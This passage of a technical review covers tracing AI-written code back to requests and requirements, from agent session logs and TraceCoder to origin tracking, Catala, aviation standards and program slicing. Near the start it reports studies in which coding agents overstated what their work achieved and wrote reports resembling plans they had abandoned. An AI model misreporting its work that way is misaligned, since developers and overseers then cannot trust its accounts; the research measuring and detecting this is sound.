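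The team also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a developer objected, and found that 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent raised a service's default limit on query results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. The edit did not have the promised effect because the user interface still requested 100 results each time, which overrode the new default.

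Studies of pull requests, the packages of changes that developers and agents submit for review, give a more favourable picture. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests by agents. The study's score is based on whether a description's length, the file types it mentions and the kind of task it describes fit the changes. On a hand-labelled sample, the score identified 55% of the misaligned descriptions. It would not detect a mismatch between "at least 1000" in a description and code that tests for `> 1000`.

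Agents' descriptions also compare well with people's on measures of similarity to the code. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) found that agents' commit messages were closer to the code than people's (0.72 against 0.68), though their pull request summaries were slightly worse (0.86 against 0.88). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also reports high similarity between agents' descriptions and their edits. But similarity scores are little help with the manager's problem, which depends on one symbol and one number, because an error in either hardly changes the score.

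Even an accurate report leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares the final reports in SWE-chat with logs of the agents' actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, the claims referred to 9.4% of the actions. This figure is somewhat low because the method matches each claim to at most one action, so "updated the tests" counts once even if it covers ten edits.

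The reports also tended to resemble plans that the agents had abandoned. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They found that the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, but they draw no conclusion about why. A developer reading such a report could believe that the agent followed steps it had dropped.

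With a log, someone can check these claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, compares each claim in a report with the session's records, guided by a list of common failures. On 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had less success with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from Anthropic. It judged that the log supported 67% of 99 sampled claims, whereas a human reader accepted 36%.

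### Recovering links afterwards

If nobody recorded why the code exists, a model can read the project's documents and suggest which passages relate to which code. Alor, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o3-mini in *Evaluating the Use of LLMs for Documentation to Code Traceability*. They chose two open-source projects recent enough that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. For each passage, a model considered all the candidate classes, methods and statements together and picked the related ones.

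| Measure | Crawl4AI | Unity Catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Best model, F1 score | 79.4% | 80.4% |
| Best older method, F1 score | 54.2% | 69.3% |

The models' explanations of the links were less reliable. Between 43% and 71% were fully correct, though more than 97% were at least partly correct. Some passages connect to code only through intermediate steps, for example from a document to an interface, then a class, then a method. Models got under 2% of the endpoints wrong, but their success in identifying the precise links between them ranged from 13% to 80%. Many of the false links arose because the models assumed that similar names meant a real connection. This mistake is easy to make with generated code, because the model that wrote the code also chose the names.

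A recovered link can also connect code to a passage that matches it but did not influence it. Suppose the company's sales handbook defines large orders as those over 1000. A model would probably link that passage to `amount > 1000` and give a sensible explanation. But if the coding assistant never saw the handbook, the number came from somewhere else and happens to match. The link is still useful to an auditor, who can cite the handbook as a company rule that supports the threshold.

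*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on links between documents. The models matched goals and issues from the Rust language project to messages in its developers' chat, and explained each match. Human assessors scored the explanations from 1 to 5 for correctness and for how well the evidence supported them. Mean scores ranged from 3.94 to 4.35, where 4 means mostly accurate with adequate evidence.

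Those scores cover only matches that the assessors had already accepted. Depending on the model, prompt and document type, 53% to 91% of the top five suggestions were valid, so an engineer using the tool would also see convincing explanations of links that don't exist. A second author rechecked a random 10% of the cases and substantially agreed with the ratings. The study covers nine topics and no links to source code, so it is weak evidence about explaining programs.

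### Asking a model whether the code meets the requirement

A correct link from a requirement to some code doesn't establish that the code meets the requirement. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models to judge whether code met its requirement without running it. They used more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct and one buggy program. The table shows the percentage of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, the set of short Python problems that North and colleagues also used.

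| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |

Every model rejected more correct programs when asked for an explanation and a fix than when asked only for a verdict. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, GPT-4o's false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. Its acceptance rate for buggy HumanEval programs fell from 2.4% to zero, so the longer prompt seems to have made it more likely to reject code whether or not the code was correct.

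Jin and Chen sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half were broad claims of faulty logic, often without an example that would expose the fault. Another 14% cited a requirement that the task did not contain, and 13% claimed a boundary error, such as `<` where the code should have `<=`. A reviewing model could make the same kind of complaint about the manager's program by insisting that `>` should be `>=`, although the request supports neither operator.

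The models' explanations were unreliable even when their verdicts were right. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 91% to 100% of their explanations described the symptom correctly, such as a wrong result. Only 38% to 75% identified the right kind of bug, depending on the model and the benchmark.

Jin and Chen reduced false rejections by running the code. Their filter ran both the original program and the model's proposed fix on a set of tests, and overturned the rejection if both passed and gave the same outputs. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. But the filter had access to the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs pass by design, and a request like the manager's comes with no such tests. Newer models have since replaced all five reviewer models, so the rates may have improved.

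### Recording each change to the code

Most programmers already keep a history of their code in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions. Git stores each set of changes as a commit, and its `blame` command shows which commit last changed a line. Git doesn't record which test failure or instruction led to the change. *TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that records both.

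1. A model writes a program from the request. TraceCoder stores each snippet, typically a line or a few lines, in a database with a key that marks its position.
2. A model writes tests, each with an input and an expected output.
3. TraceCoder runs the tests. When one fails, it sends the failure and the code to a model, which returns an explanation and a revised file.
4. TraceCoder compares the two files. Unchanged snippets keep their keys. If a snippet has changed, TraceCoder disables the old row without deleting it and adds a new row that points back to it.
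5. It attaches the failed test, the round number, the failure output and the model's explanation to the new row. It then adds another test and repeats the process until everything passes or it reaches a limit.

TraceCoder uses strings as keys for snippets instead of line numbers, because inserting one line renumbers all those below it. The strings sort with digits first, then capitals, then lower-case letters. The first snippet gets the key `V`, from the middle of that range, and one added after it gets `k`. A snippet inserted between them gets `c`, which is halfway. Between neighbours such as `0` and `1`, the new key is longer, `0V`, so a snippet can always be inserted without changing existing keys.

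Suppose the first draft of the manager's program forgot about refunds and gave North a total of 2700. A test catches this, and a model repairs the condition, which has the key `k` and comes just before a line with the key `s`. The database would then hold two versions of the condition:

| Key | Snippet | Status | Recorded cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| `k` | `if order["amount"] > 1000:` | Disabled in round 1 | None |
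| `o` | `if order["kind"] == "sale" and order["amount"] > 1000:` | Current, replaces `k` | Refund test: expected North 1200, got 2700 |

An auditor can see why the program tests for sales. But the choice to drop refunds rather than subtract them came from the model that wrote the refund test. If the model had written the test for subtraction instead, the expected value would have been −300, and the history would look just as orderly.

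The history contains even less about `> 1000`, which was in the first draft and never failed a test. Alssadi and colleagues interpret a snippet without failures as code the model got right the first time. Here, the absence of failures only means that no test checked the model's guess.

In TraceCoder's main experiment, on 30 small Python tasks, 30% of snippets had a recorded repair. Eighteen programs passed their initial tests with no repairs, and ten were still failing or facing new tests at the six-round limit. Some model-written tests had wrong expected outputs, so a line's recorded cause can be a mistake in the test. TraceCoder copies the failure output directly from the testing software, so that part of the record is more trustworthy than the model's explanation beside it.

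### Connecting sessions to commits and written plans

TraceCoder records only the work of its own agent. Other tools capture sessions with ordinary coding agents and connect them to Git. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count 5,851 sessions and 14,459 commits from 205 projects in SWE-chat, which comes from one such tool. In 2026, the makers of the Cursor code editor proposed Agent Trace, an open format that connects ranges of lines in a file to the conversation and model that produced them, so that different tools can read the same history.

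These logs cover actions most completely, because the software around the agent records each command and edit as it happens. They contain much less of the model's reasoning. Only 11.5% of the SWE-chat sessions include any, and the median entry is 40 characters long, which suggests a summary rather than the full text.

Another approach is to write down more of the intent before the model starts coding. GitHub's Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit released in 2025, has an agent expand a request into a text file of user stories and numbered requirements. The agent then writes a technical plan and a list of tasks, each with the files to change and the user story it serves. Developers can keep these files in Git next to the code, where they act as trace links in plain English.

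Spec Kit's template also includes an instruction to mark unclear points for clarification instead of guessing. An agent that followed it carefully would mark both "large" and "leaving out refunds" in the manager's request. If the agent instead wrote "orders above 1000" as a numbered requirement, the guess would look like something the manager had asked for. Spec Kit's files are prose that can't be checked mechanically, so a person or a model still has to interpret them and decide whether the code satisfies them.

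### What a complete log would hold

If the manager's company kept the request, the model's reasoning, each edit, each test run and the final commit, an auditor looking into North's total a year later could answer most of the obvious questions.

| Auditor's question | Evidence in the log |
|---|---|
| Who asked for the program, and when? | The manager's request, at 9:02 on 3 March |
| Which model wrote `> 1000`? | The edit at 9:03, with the model's name and version |
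| Did the manager mention 1000 first? | No earlier message contains the number |
| What did the manager see before accepting? | A test run with North at 1200 and South at 2000 |
| Who accepted the program? | The manager, at 9:06 |
| Did "large" mean over 1000, at least 1000 or something else? | None |

From the log, the auditor can tell that the manager did not type the threshold, and can see whom to ask about it. The manager's acceptance is weak evidence for the model's reading, because a busy person may have checked only South, where all three readings give the same result. If the agent had asked at 9:02 whether an order of exactly 1000 counts as large, the log would include the manager's reply, and the auditor could trace the choice of `>` or `>=` to a person.

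## How a domain-specific language links its source to requirements and to compiled code

A DSL compiler can trace code more precisely than a session log can, because it works entirely by rules and can record which part of its input each part of its output came from. This makes it easy to keep links between the source code and the compiled code. Links between the source code and the requirements are harder because someone has to write them, though a few DSLs provide a place for them.

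### The parts of a small language

Suppose the company wants its database to run the manager's pipeline, which means translating it into SQL.

```
from orders
filter kind == "sale"
filter amount > 1000
group region: sum amount
```

The language needs a *grammar*, which defines what counts as a program. For this one, three rules are enough:

```
pipeline ::= "from" name step*
step     ::= "filter" test | "group" name ":" "sum" name
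test     ::= name operator value
```

A parser uses the grammar to turn the text into a syntax tree, and stores a line and column number with each node. The last step of the pipeline is the outermost node, since it works on the output of all the others:

```
group(region, sum(amount),
  filter(amount > 1000,
    filter(kind == "sale",
      from(orders))))
```

The compiler then connects each name to what it refers to. It checks that `orders` is a table and that `amount` is a numeric column in it. The result is a *semantic model* of the program. If someone types `amout`, the compiler can point to line 3 because the node still has its position.

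From here, an interpreter can run the model directly, and everything it does belongs to a node with a known position. A code generator instead writes a program in another language:

```sql
SELECT region, SUM(amount)
FROM orders
WHERE kind = 'sale' AND amount > 1000
GROUP BY region
```

The database knows nothing about the pipeline. Unless the generator passes the positions on, the trace links end here.

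### Origin tracking

*Origin tracking* (van Deursen, Klint and Tip, 1992) gives a method for passing them on. It applies to term rewriting, in which a tool repeatedly replaces parts of a tree that match a pattern. Two rewrite rules can translate the manager's pipeline. Their capital letters are variables that match any subtree.

```
1. filter(P, filter(Q, T))          →  filter(Q and P, T)
2. group(K, A, filter(P, from(T)))  →  select(K, A, T, P, K)
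```

The first rule merges two filters. The second builds an SQL query from a column, a total, a table, a condition and a column to group by. Spoofax's *Origin Tracking*, a page in the documentation of a toolkit for building languages, summarises how each replacement gets its origins:

- Anything outside the matched part keeps its origin.
- Whatever a variable matched keeps its origin wherever the rule puts it.
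- A piece that appears identically on both sides of the rule keeps its origin.
- The top node of the replacement gets the top node of the matched part as its origin.

In the manager's pipeline, rule 1 matches the two filters, with `amount > 1000` as `P` and `kind == "sale"` as `Q`. Rule 2 then matches the whole tree. The finished query has these origins:

| Part of the SQL | How it got its origin | Origin |
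|---|---|---|
| The `SELECT` query as a whole | Top node in rule 2 | `group`, line 4 |
| `region`, in both places | Variable `K` in rule 2 | `region`, line 4 |
| `SUM(amount)` | Variable `A` in rule 2 | `sum amount`, line 4 |
| `orders` | Variable `T` in both rules | `orders`, line 1 |
| `kind = 'sale'` | Variable `Q` in rule 1, then `P` in rule 2 | Line 2 |
| `amount > 1000` | Variable `P` in both rules | Line 3 |
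| `AND` | Created by rule 1, below the top node | None |

The `AND` is there because the pipeline has two filters in a row, so no single line accounts for it. *Origin Tracking in Attribute Grammars*, by Williams and Van Wyk, describes a later variant in which every node that a rule creates gets the top of the matched part as its origin. That would link the `AND` to line 3 but not to line 2, although it depends equally on both.

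Origins also show little about what a translation removed. If the pipeline had another line, `filter amount > 0`, an optimiser could drop it, since every amount over 1000 is also over 0, and nothing in the SQL would link back to that line. Williams and Van Wyk give the example of a rule that simplifies 1 × 4 to 4. The 4 keeps its origin, but the link doesn't show that the rule removed a multiplication. They solve this by recording more for each node, including the part of the tree the rule matched, what replaced it, and a label for the transformation.

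Working tools often do less than this. Spoofax keeps only one origin per node, and its documentation calls the current implementation "rather limited and confusing to users".

In *Tracing Program Transformations with String Origins*, Inostroza, van der Storm and Erdweg avoid the gaps by labelling text instead of tree nodes. Every character of the output can be traced to the input, to the generator's own code, or to both if the generator joined pieces from each. In the manager's query, `1000` would be traced to the pipeline and `AND` to the line of the generator that wrote it, so an auditor who doubts the `AND` would know to inspect the generator.

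### Debugging in the source notation

Web developers use similar links when they debug code that a compiler translated into JavaScript. The compiler writes a *source map*, a file that matches positions in the generated code to positions in the source. Each full entry gives a position in the output, a source file, and a line and column in that file, sometimes with the original name. The browser can then pause on a line of the source while it runs the generated code. Source maps are for web code, but in a similar map for the SQL, the entry for the manager's threshold test would match line 3, column 24 of the SQL to line 3, column 7 of the pipeline, counting columns from zero.

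A source map contains positions but not the rules that connect them. An incorrect map doesn't change how the program runs, so an outdated one can go unnoticed until someone debugs with it.

Even with correct source positions, a programmer who steps through the program may see intermediate expressions that nobody wrote. This happens with *syntactic sugar*, convenient notation that the compiler rewrites into a smaller core language. In *Resugaring*, Pombrio and Krishnamurthi (2014) convert the steps of the core program back into the notation the programmer used.

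Suppose the pipeline language allows `or` in filters, and its compiler rewrites `X or Y` as `let t = X in if t then t else Y`. The company has also started recording exchanges, and the manager wants to include them. For an order marked as an exchange, the test runs like this:

| Step in the core language | Step shown to the programmer |
|---|---|
| `let t = (kind == "sale") in if t then t else kind == "exchange"` | `kind == "sale" or kind == "exchange"` |
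| `let t = false in if t then t else kind == "exchange"` | `false or kind == "exchange"` |
| `if false then false else kind == "exchange"` | Skipped |
| `kind == "exchange"` | `kind == "exchange"` |
| `true` | `true` |

The third step has no equivalent in the source notation, so the tool leaves it out. Pombrio and Krishnamurthi prove that each step the tool shows stands for one or more real steps in the core program. They checked part of the system with the proof assistant Coq and applied it to three very different languages. *Hygienic Resugaring of Compositional Desugaring* (Pombrio and Krishnamurthi, 2015) extended the method to almost arbitrary rewriting rules. *Resugaring* (Pombrio, 2018) applied the same idea to scoping and types, because a compiler that checks types only after rewriting can report errors in terms the programmer never wrote. *Semantics Lifting for Syntactic Sugar* (2024)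 instead derives evaluation rules for the convenient notation itself, before any program runs.

These steps explain how the program evaluates one order. Finding out which orders went into North's total requires run-time provenance, which tracks data instead of code.

### Semantic preservation

A compiler can keep every link intact and still produce the wrong program. With exchanges included, the manager's second line becomes `filter kind == "sale" or kind == "exchange"`. A careless generator might merge the two filters without adding brackets:

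```sql
WHERE kind = 'sale' OR kind = 'exchange' AND amount > 1000
```

SQL applies `AND` before `OR`, so this query accepts sales of any size. On the original five orders, it returns 2200 for North and 2400 for South instead of 1200 and 2000, even though both tests still have the right origins.

The generator has violated semantic preservation. For a simple language like this one, in which each program computes one result from its data, the property is

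$$\forall p\ \forall x:\quad [\![\,C(p)\,]\!]_{\text{SQL}}(x)=[\![\,p\,]\!]_{\text{pipeline}}(x)$$

Here *p* is a source program, *C*(*p*) is the compiler's output, *x* is the data, and the double brackets stand for what a program computes under the rules of its language. The equation must hold for every program and all data, so tests can reveal violations but cannot prove that there are none.

For C, the definition has to be looser, because the language leaves the result of some operations undefined. CompCert, a C compiler whose main stages Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved correct in Coq, has a guarantee of this form:

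$$p\ \text{has no undefined behaviour}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{Beh}(C(p))\subseteq \text{Beh}(p)$$

A compiled program must do only what its source program allows. In a study published in 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with random programs and found more than 300 bugs, many of them in the widely used GCC and LLVM. The errors they found in CompCert were in parts that its correctness proof did not cover.

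*Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, uses semantic preservation to distinguish language models from compilers. If a compiler changes a program's meaning, that is a bug, but language models don't guarantee that meaning is preserved, because their output varies and requests are ambiguous. The article therefore rejects the popular comparison of people who doubt AI-generated code to the assembly programmers who once resisted C. Its author had met engineers who made this comparison and expected people to stop reading code altogether.

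The article makes an exception for properties that the source language can't express. Cryptographic code, for example, should take the same time whatever the secret key is, because an attacker can learn about the key from differences in timing. The equation above covers only results, so a compiler can satisfy it and still introduce such differences. For a long time, programmers had to write this kind of code in assembly. Trail of Bits has since extended the LLVM compiler to preserve constant timing.

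In the article's main example, three leading models translated a C function into Python. The function adds one to an integer, and all three models wrote `return n + 1`. None mentioned that Python integers can grow without limit, while adding one to the largest C integer has no defined result. This is a weak example of a broken guarantee, because the Python function returns the same result as the C function wherever C defines one, and CompCert's definition would allow any result where C doesn't. The translation could still break a program whose author relied on how a particular compiler handled overflow. That reliance is part of the author's intent, but it isn't stated in the C code.

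The article also treats determinism and semantic preservation as closely connected, though a tool can have one without the other. The generator that omits the brackets makes the same mistake every time, and a model that always picks the most likely token can repeat an error just as consistently.

The comparison with compilers is also limited because the equation requires a source with a defined meaning. The pipeline has one, but the manager's request fits at least three programs, so a translator has no single meaning to preserve. The comparison is fairer when a model translates existing code, as in the Bun port. When a necessary step disappeared from Bun's release builds, the translation had failed to preserve the code's meaning.

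### Law beside the code

Semantic preservation covers only the steps from the source program onward, so it does not help an auditor find where a rule in the source came from. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed Catala, a DSL for laws that amount to calculations, such as those on taxes and family benefits. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with each paragraph followed by the code that implements it.

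Their main example is Section 121 of the US tax code, about profit from selling a home. Slightly simplified, three of its paragraphs look like this:

| Paragraph | Rule | Catala code |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The profit is not taxable income if the seller owned and lived in the home for two of the last five years | `rule requirements_met under condition requirements_ownership_met and requirements_usage_met` |
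| (b)(1) | At most $250,000 is exempt | `definition gain_cap equals $250,000` |
| (b)(2)(A) | Some married couples can exempt $500,000 | `exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies consequence equals $500,000` |

Laws usually state a general rule first and exceptions later. A Python programmer would probably combine the last two paragraphs into one `if` statement, which would no longer match either paragraph. Catala keeps them apart and combines them when it compiles the program, into a term of this form:

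$$\langle e_1,\ldots,e_n \mid c :- v\rangle$$

The program evaluates the exceptions *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e<sub>n</sub>* first. If exactly one applies, its value is the result. If none applies, the result is the general value *v* when the condition *c* is true, and the term has no value when *c* is false. If two exceptions apply, the program stops with an error and shows where both definitions are, because either the programmer made a mistake or the law contradicts itself. For a couple who qualify under (b)(2)(A), one exception applies and the cap is $500,000.

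While a program runs, Catala's interpreter can also log each definition it uses, with its position in both the code and the law. By contrast, in the French administration that Merigoux and colleagues studied, lawyers wrote a separate description of the law in ordinary language, and programmers worked from that, often without going back to the statute.

Formalising a law also exposes decisions that the text leaves open. Catala has no built-in length for a year, so whoever translates "2 years" must choose a number of days. The Section 121 program uses 730, based on a tax regulation that defines a year as 365 days.

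The side-by-side layout helps reveal requirements that a program omits, because a paragraph with no code after it stands out. Merigoux and colleagues translated the 27 articles on French family benefits into a program and compared it with OpenFisca, the software behind the official simulator. They found that OpenFisca had missed an exemption from the income cap for some families in overseas territories, and its maintainers corrected the error.

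Whether the layout helps lawyers notice small errors is less clear. In a trial with 18 law students, the researchers replaced a `<=` with `>=` in the code for Section 121. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law says, and only two of the seven spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues find this encouraging after two hours of training, but the other five approved a reversed comparison with the law right beside it.

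To link Catala source to compiled code, the language's developers used the F\* proof assistant to prove that the most delicate stage of the compiler preserves meaning. The usual proof matches each step of the source program to steps of the compiled one, but this failed for Catala because the compiled code delays evaluating an exception until it needs the value. They instead proved that, for each step of the source program, the compiled versions of the program before and after that step eventually reach the same point. A Catala program and its translation therefore produce matching values.

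The proof took a month and about 3,500 lines. It covers a single stage of the compiler, roughly 100 lines out of 13,000, and doesn't handle every feature of the language. The proved version of that stage is a separate program from the compiler people use, and the researchers rely on reading the two versions side by side to check that they match.

### Language models and legal code

Translating law by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) tested models on translating 89 provisions of French law into Catala. GPT-4.1 wrote syntactically valid code for 2.2% of them with no examples and 88.8% with 16. The best models with further training on Catala reached 93.3%. These figures don't show how often the code was correct, because it was compared with human translations and not run. One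 model lost points for writing "up to 30 April" where the human translation had "before 1 May", although the two conditions are equivalent.

Some of the errors would leave misleading trace links. One model missed an exception introduced by "sauf" ("except"), and several outputs contained dates that were not in the provision. In a Catala file, such a date would appear directly below an article that doesn't mention it. The human translations also contained dates from outside the provision, so a reader can't assume that the nearest paragraph is the source of everything in the code.

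*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a system in which a model translates law into an extended form of Catala. The paper treats this translation as a random process and keeps it separate from a small trusted core that does not depend on the model. This separation protects the reasoning that follows, but if the model misread an article of the law, the answer would still be wrong.

Even an expert can link code to the right article of a statute and miss a rule elsewhere. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program to decide whether a Korean company counted as a small or medium enterprise on a given date. A rule that let companies keep their old status until 31 March 2018 is in the notes at the end of a 2014 amendment, and the main text of the statute doesn't mention it. Bae compared the program's results with what listed companies had reported in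 10,901 company-years. Adding that rule to the program raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

Part of the rule can be read in two ways. The companies' reports supported Bae's reading in 130 of the 189 company-years where the two readings gave different answers, which favours it but doesn't settle the question. Most studies of legal code written by models grade it against a program or answers written by someone who read the same law. Bae points out that such code can score well by making the same mistakes as that person.

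### Traceability in regulated software

In aviation and the car industry, trace links are compulsory. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires developers to link system requirements to software requirements, and software requirements to source code, in both directions. They must also link requirements to tests and test results. Developers can follow the links down from the requirements to find any that were not implemented, and up from the code to find any that no requirement calls for. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, has similar rules for safety requirements.

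DO-178C calls decisions like the manager's threshold *derived requirements*, meaning requirements that developers introduced and cannot trace to a higher-level requirement. Developers must give a reason for each derived requirement and pass the requirement to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. If the manager's program ran on an aircraft, the model's choice of 1000 would need a written reason before anyone approved the code.

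For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the standard also requires developers to separately verify any instructions the compiler adds that don't trace to a source statement.

Engineers can avoid reviewing generated source code by using a *qualified* generator, which has itself gone through a similarly strict process. SCADE, a graphical DSL for control systems, has a qualified generator that produces C. Engineers review the SCADE model and can skip certain checks on the C. Qualification is evidence of careful development and testing, which is weaker than a proof of semantic preservation. A language model would be very hard to qualify this way, since nobody can write requirements for its internal steps and trace its weights to them. A model could still draft the SCADE program, which engineers would review like any other source.

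With an unqualified generator, developers need other evidence about the code. Ewen Denney and Bernd Fischer worked on this problem at NASA in the 2000s, using generators that produced statistics and navigation programs. To check each program for errors such as reading outside an array, a verifier produced *verification conditions*, logical formulas that must all be true for the program to be safe. These formulas are long and hard to connect to the code, so a reviewer may not know what a failed one means.

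In *Explaining Verification Conditions*, Denney and Fischer attach labels to the rules that produce the formulas. A label might record that part of a formula comes from a loop condition at a certain line. The labels stay attached as the verifier simplifies the formulas, much as origins do in term rewriting. A tool then turns the labels into English text that explains where a formula came from and what it is for, but not why it is true.

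The verification tool AutoCert recovered links that generated code had lost. Navigation software depends on physical units and coordinate frames, which may not appear explicitly in either the model or the code. AutoCert identified these concepts in the code, checked that the code used them consistently, and wrote a report for reviewers. A proof supported each link, unlike a link that a language model suggests because two names are similar.

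### Where the links break

People sometimes change generated code by hand. Suppose a colleague corrects the manager's SQL to `amount >= 1000` and leaves the pipeline as it is. The source no longer describes the program in use, and the next run of the generator will undo the correction. Busch (2026), in *Hybrid Code Generation*, recalls similar hand edits in a project that generated web applications from diagrams. The team often fixed a bug in the generated code first, then looked for the template it came from, fixed that too, and regenerated everything to check. Inostroza and colleagues use their text labels to mark regions that people may edit, and copy the edits into each new version, but this doesn't record the reasons for the edits.

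Names can also clash. If the orders table has a column called `total` and the generator uses `total` for something else, the database may use the wrong one. Inostroza and colleagues compare where each name came from and rename the generator's version.

Links also break where part of a program is written outside the DSL. Merigoux and colleagues describe the system that calculated French income tax as 80,000 lines in an in-house DSL plus 6,000 lines of hand-written C, which manipulated tens of thousands of global variables. The DSL's compiler cannot trace rules written in C. Only a handful of experts could audit even the part in the DSL, so people who work in a field may not be able to read a language made for it.

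A library can hide meaning even within the domain-specific language. If someone adds a ready-made `large_orders` filter, the pipeline matches the request even more closely, but the choice between `>` and `>=` is now in a file the manager is unlikely to open. Trail of Bits recommends that models assemble programs from verified components instead of, for example, writing their own login code. This leaves less new code to check, but someone still has to check whether each component does what this particular user wants.

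Finally, the concepts of a language may not fit the request. The pipeline can drop refunds but can't subtract them, because it only adds up the rows that pass its filters. If the manager wants net figures, someone must make the refunds negative before the data reaches the pipeline, and the program won't contain that rule. *Large Language Models for Executable Tax Code Generation* (2024) reports a similar difficulty with Catala. Models struggled because the meaning of tax rules depends so much on context, so the paper introduces another language, Dagger, designed to handle context more as legal documents do.

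Some rules can't be fully expressed in any programming language. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) notes that tax law suits executable languages because relatively few of its terms are open to interpretation. Bae also examined German rules on how many operations of a certain kind a hospital must perform. For a hospital below the minimum, permission to continue depends on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Over four years of decisions, the share of such hospitals that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64%. A program can take the insurer's decision as an input, but the trace link then ends at the insurer.

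## Explaining a single result with slices, provenance and execution traces

Someone who doubts a figure usually wants an explanation of that figure rather than of the whole program. If the manager asks why North's total is 1200, a tool can start from the total and work backwards through the run that produced it. The tool needs only the code, the data and a record of the run, so it works the same way whether a person or a model wrote the program.

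In the examples below, o1 to o5 are the company's five orders. North's sale of 1200 is o1, its sale of 1000 is o2 and its refund of 1500 is o3. South's two sales are o4 and o5.

### Program slicing

Suppose the manager's Python program now also counts refunds and corrects an abbreviation that some salespeople use for North:

```python
1   totals = {}
2   refunds = 0
3   for order in orders:
4       if order["kind"] == "refund":
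5           refunds = refunds + 1
6       if order["kind"] == "sale" and order["amount"] > 1000:
7           region = order["region"]
8           if region == "N.":
9               region = "North"
10          totals[region] = totals.get(region, 0) + order["amount"]
11  print(totals["North"])
```

Several of these lines have nothing to do with the total. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) gives a method for removing them automatically. The user picks a point in the program and some variables, here `totals` at line 11. A *slice* is any version of the program, made only by deleting statements, that still runs and gives those variables the same values at that point. An earlier study found that experienced programmers do something like this in their heads when they debug.

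A slicer works backwards through two kinds of dependence. Line 10 has a *data dependence* on line 7 because it uses the value of `region` that line 7 sets. It has a *control dependence* on line 6 because the test on line 6 determines whether line 10 runs. The slicer keeps adding lines that the slice depends on until it finds no more.

Weiser's slices are *static*, so they must be right for every input. *Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988) introduced slices for a single run. None of the manager's five orders used the abbreviation, so line 9 never ran, and the dynamic slice can leave out both that line and the test on line 8.

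| Version | Lines kept, apart from the final `print` |
|---|---|
| Static slice for `totals` | 1, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Dynamic slice for North's total in this run | 1, 3, 6, 7, 10 |

Korel and Laski also treat each element of an array as a separate variable, while the static methods of the time treated the whole array as one variable. In one of their examples, a program sorts two numbers that are already in order. The dynamic slice for the second number contains only the lines that read the input and print the output, because nothing in between changed that number.

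Static slices often contain lines that don't affect the result. Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because whether a line affects the result can depend on whether an earlier computation finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. Practical slicers therefore keep any line that might affect the result.

### Where a database result came from

A slice picks out code, but the manager may want to know which orders went into the total. In databases, this is a question of *provenance*. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) divided it into *why-provenance* and *where-provenance*. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains both using a *witness*, a set of input rows that is enough to make a given row appear in the answer. The why-provenance of a row is a set of such witnesses, which the database can calculate from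 the query. The where-provenance of a value is the set of cells that the query copied it from.

For the North row of the manager's SQL query, the answers are:

| Part of the answer | Provenance |
|---|---|
| The row for North | Why: {{o1}} |
| The word "North" | Where: the region cell of o1 |
| The number 1200 | Where: none, because the query computed it |

The last line is correct even though o1 has 1200 in its amount cell. The query added up a list of amounts that happened to have one entry, and did not copy the cell.

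*Provenance semirings*, which Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced in 2007, keep more detail. Each input row gets a label, and the query combines labels as it combines rows. As *Query By Provenance* (2016) explains, multiplication stands for rows used together and addition for alternative ways to get the same result. A filter multiplies a row's label by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it fails. (A semiring is a set with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules of arithmetic, but not necessarily with subtraction or division.)

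Suppose another table has a row m1, which records that Ana manages North, and a query lists the managers of regions with at least one sale of 1000 or more. Ana is on the list, with the provenance

$$m_1\cdot o_1+m_1\cdot o_2$$

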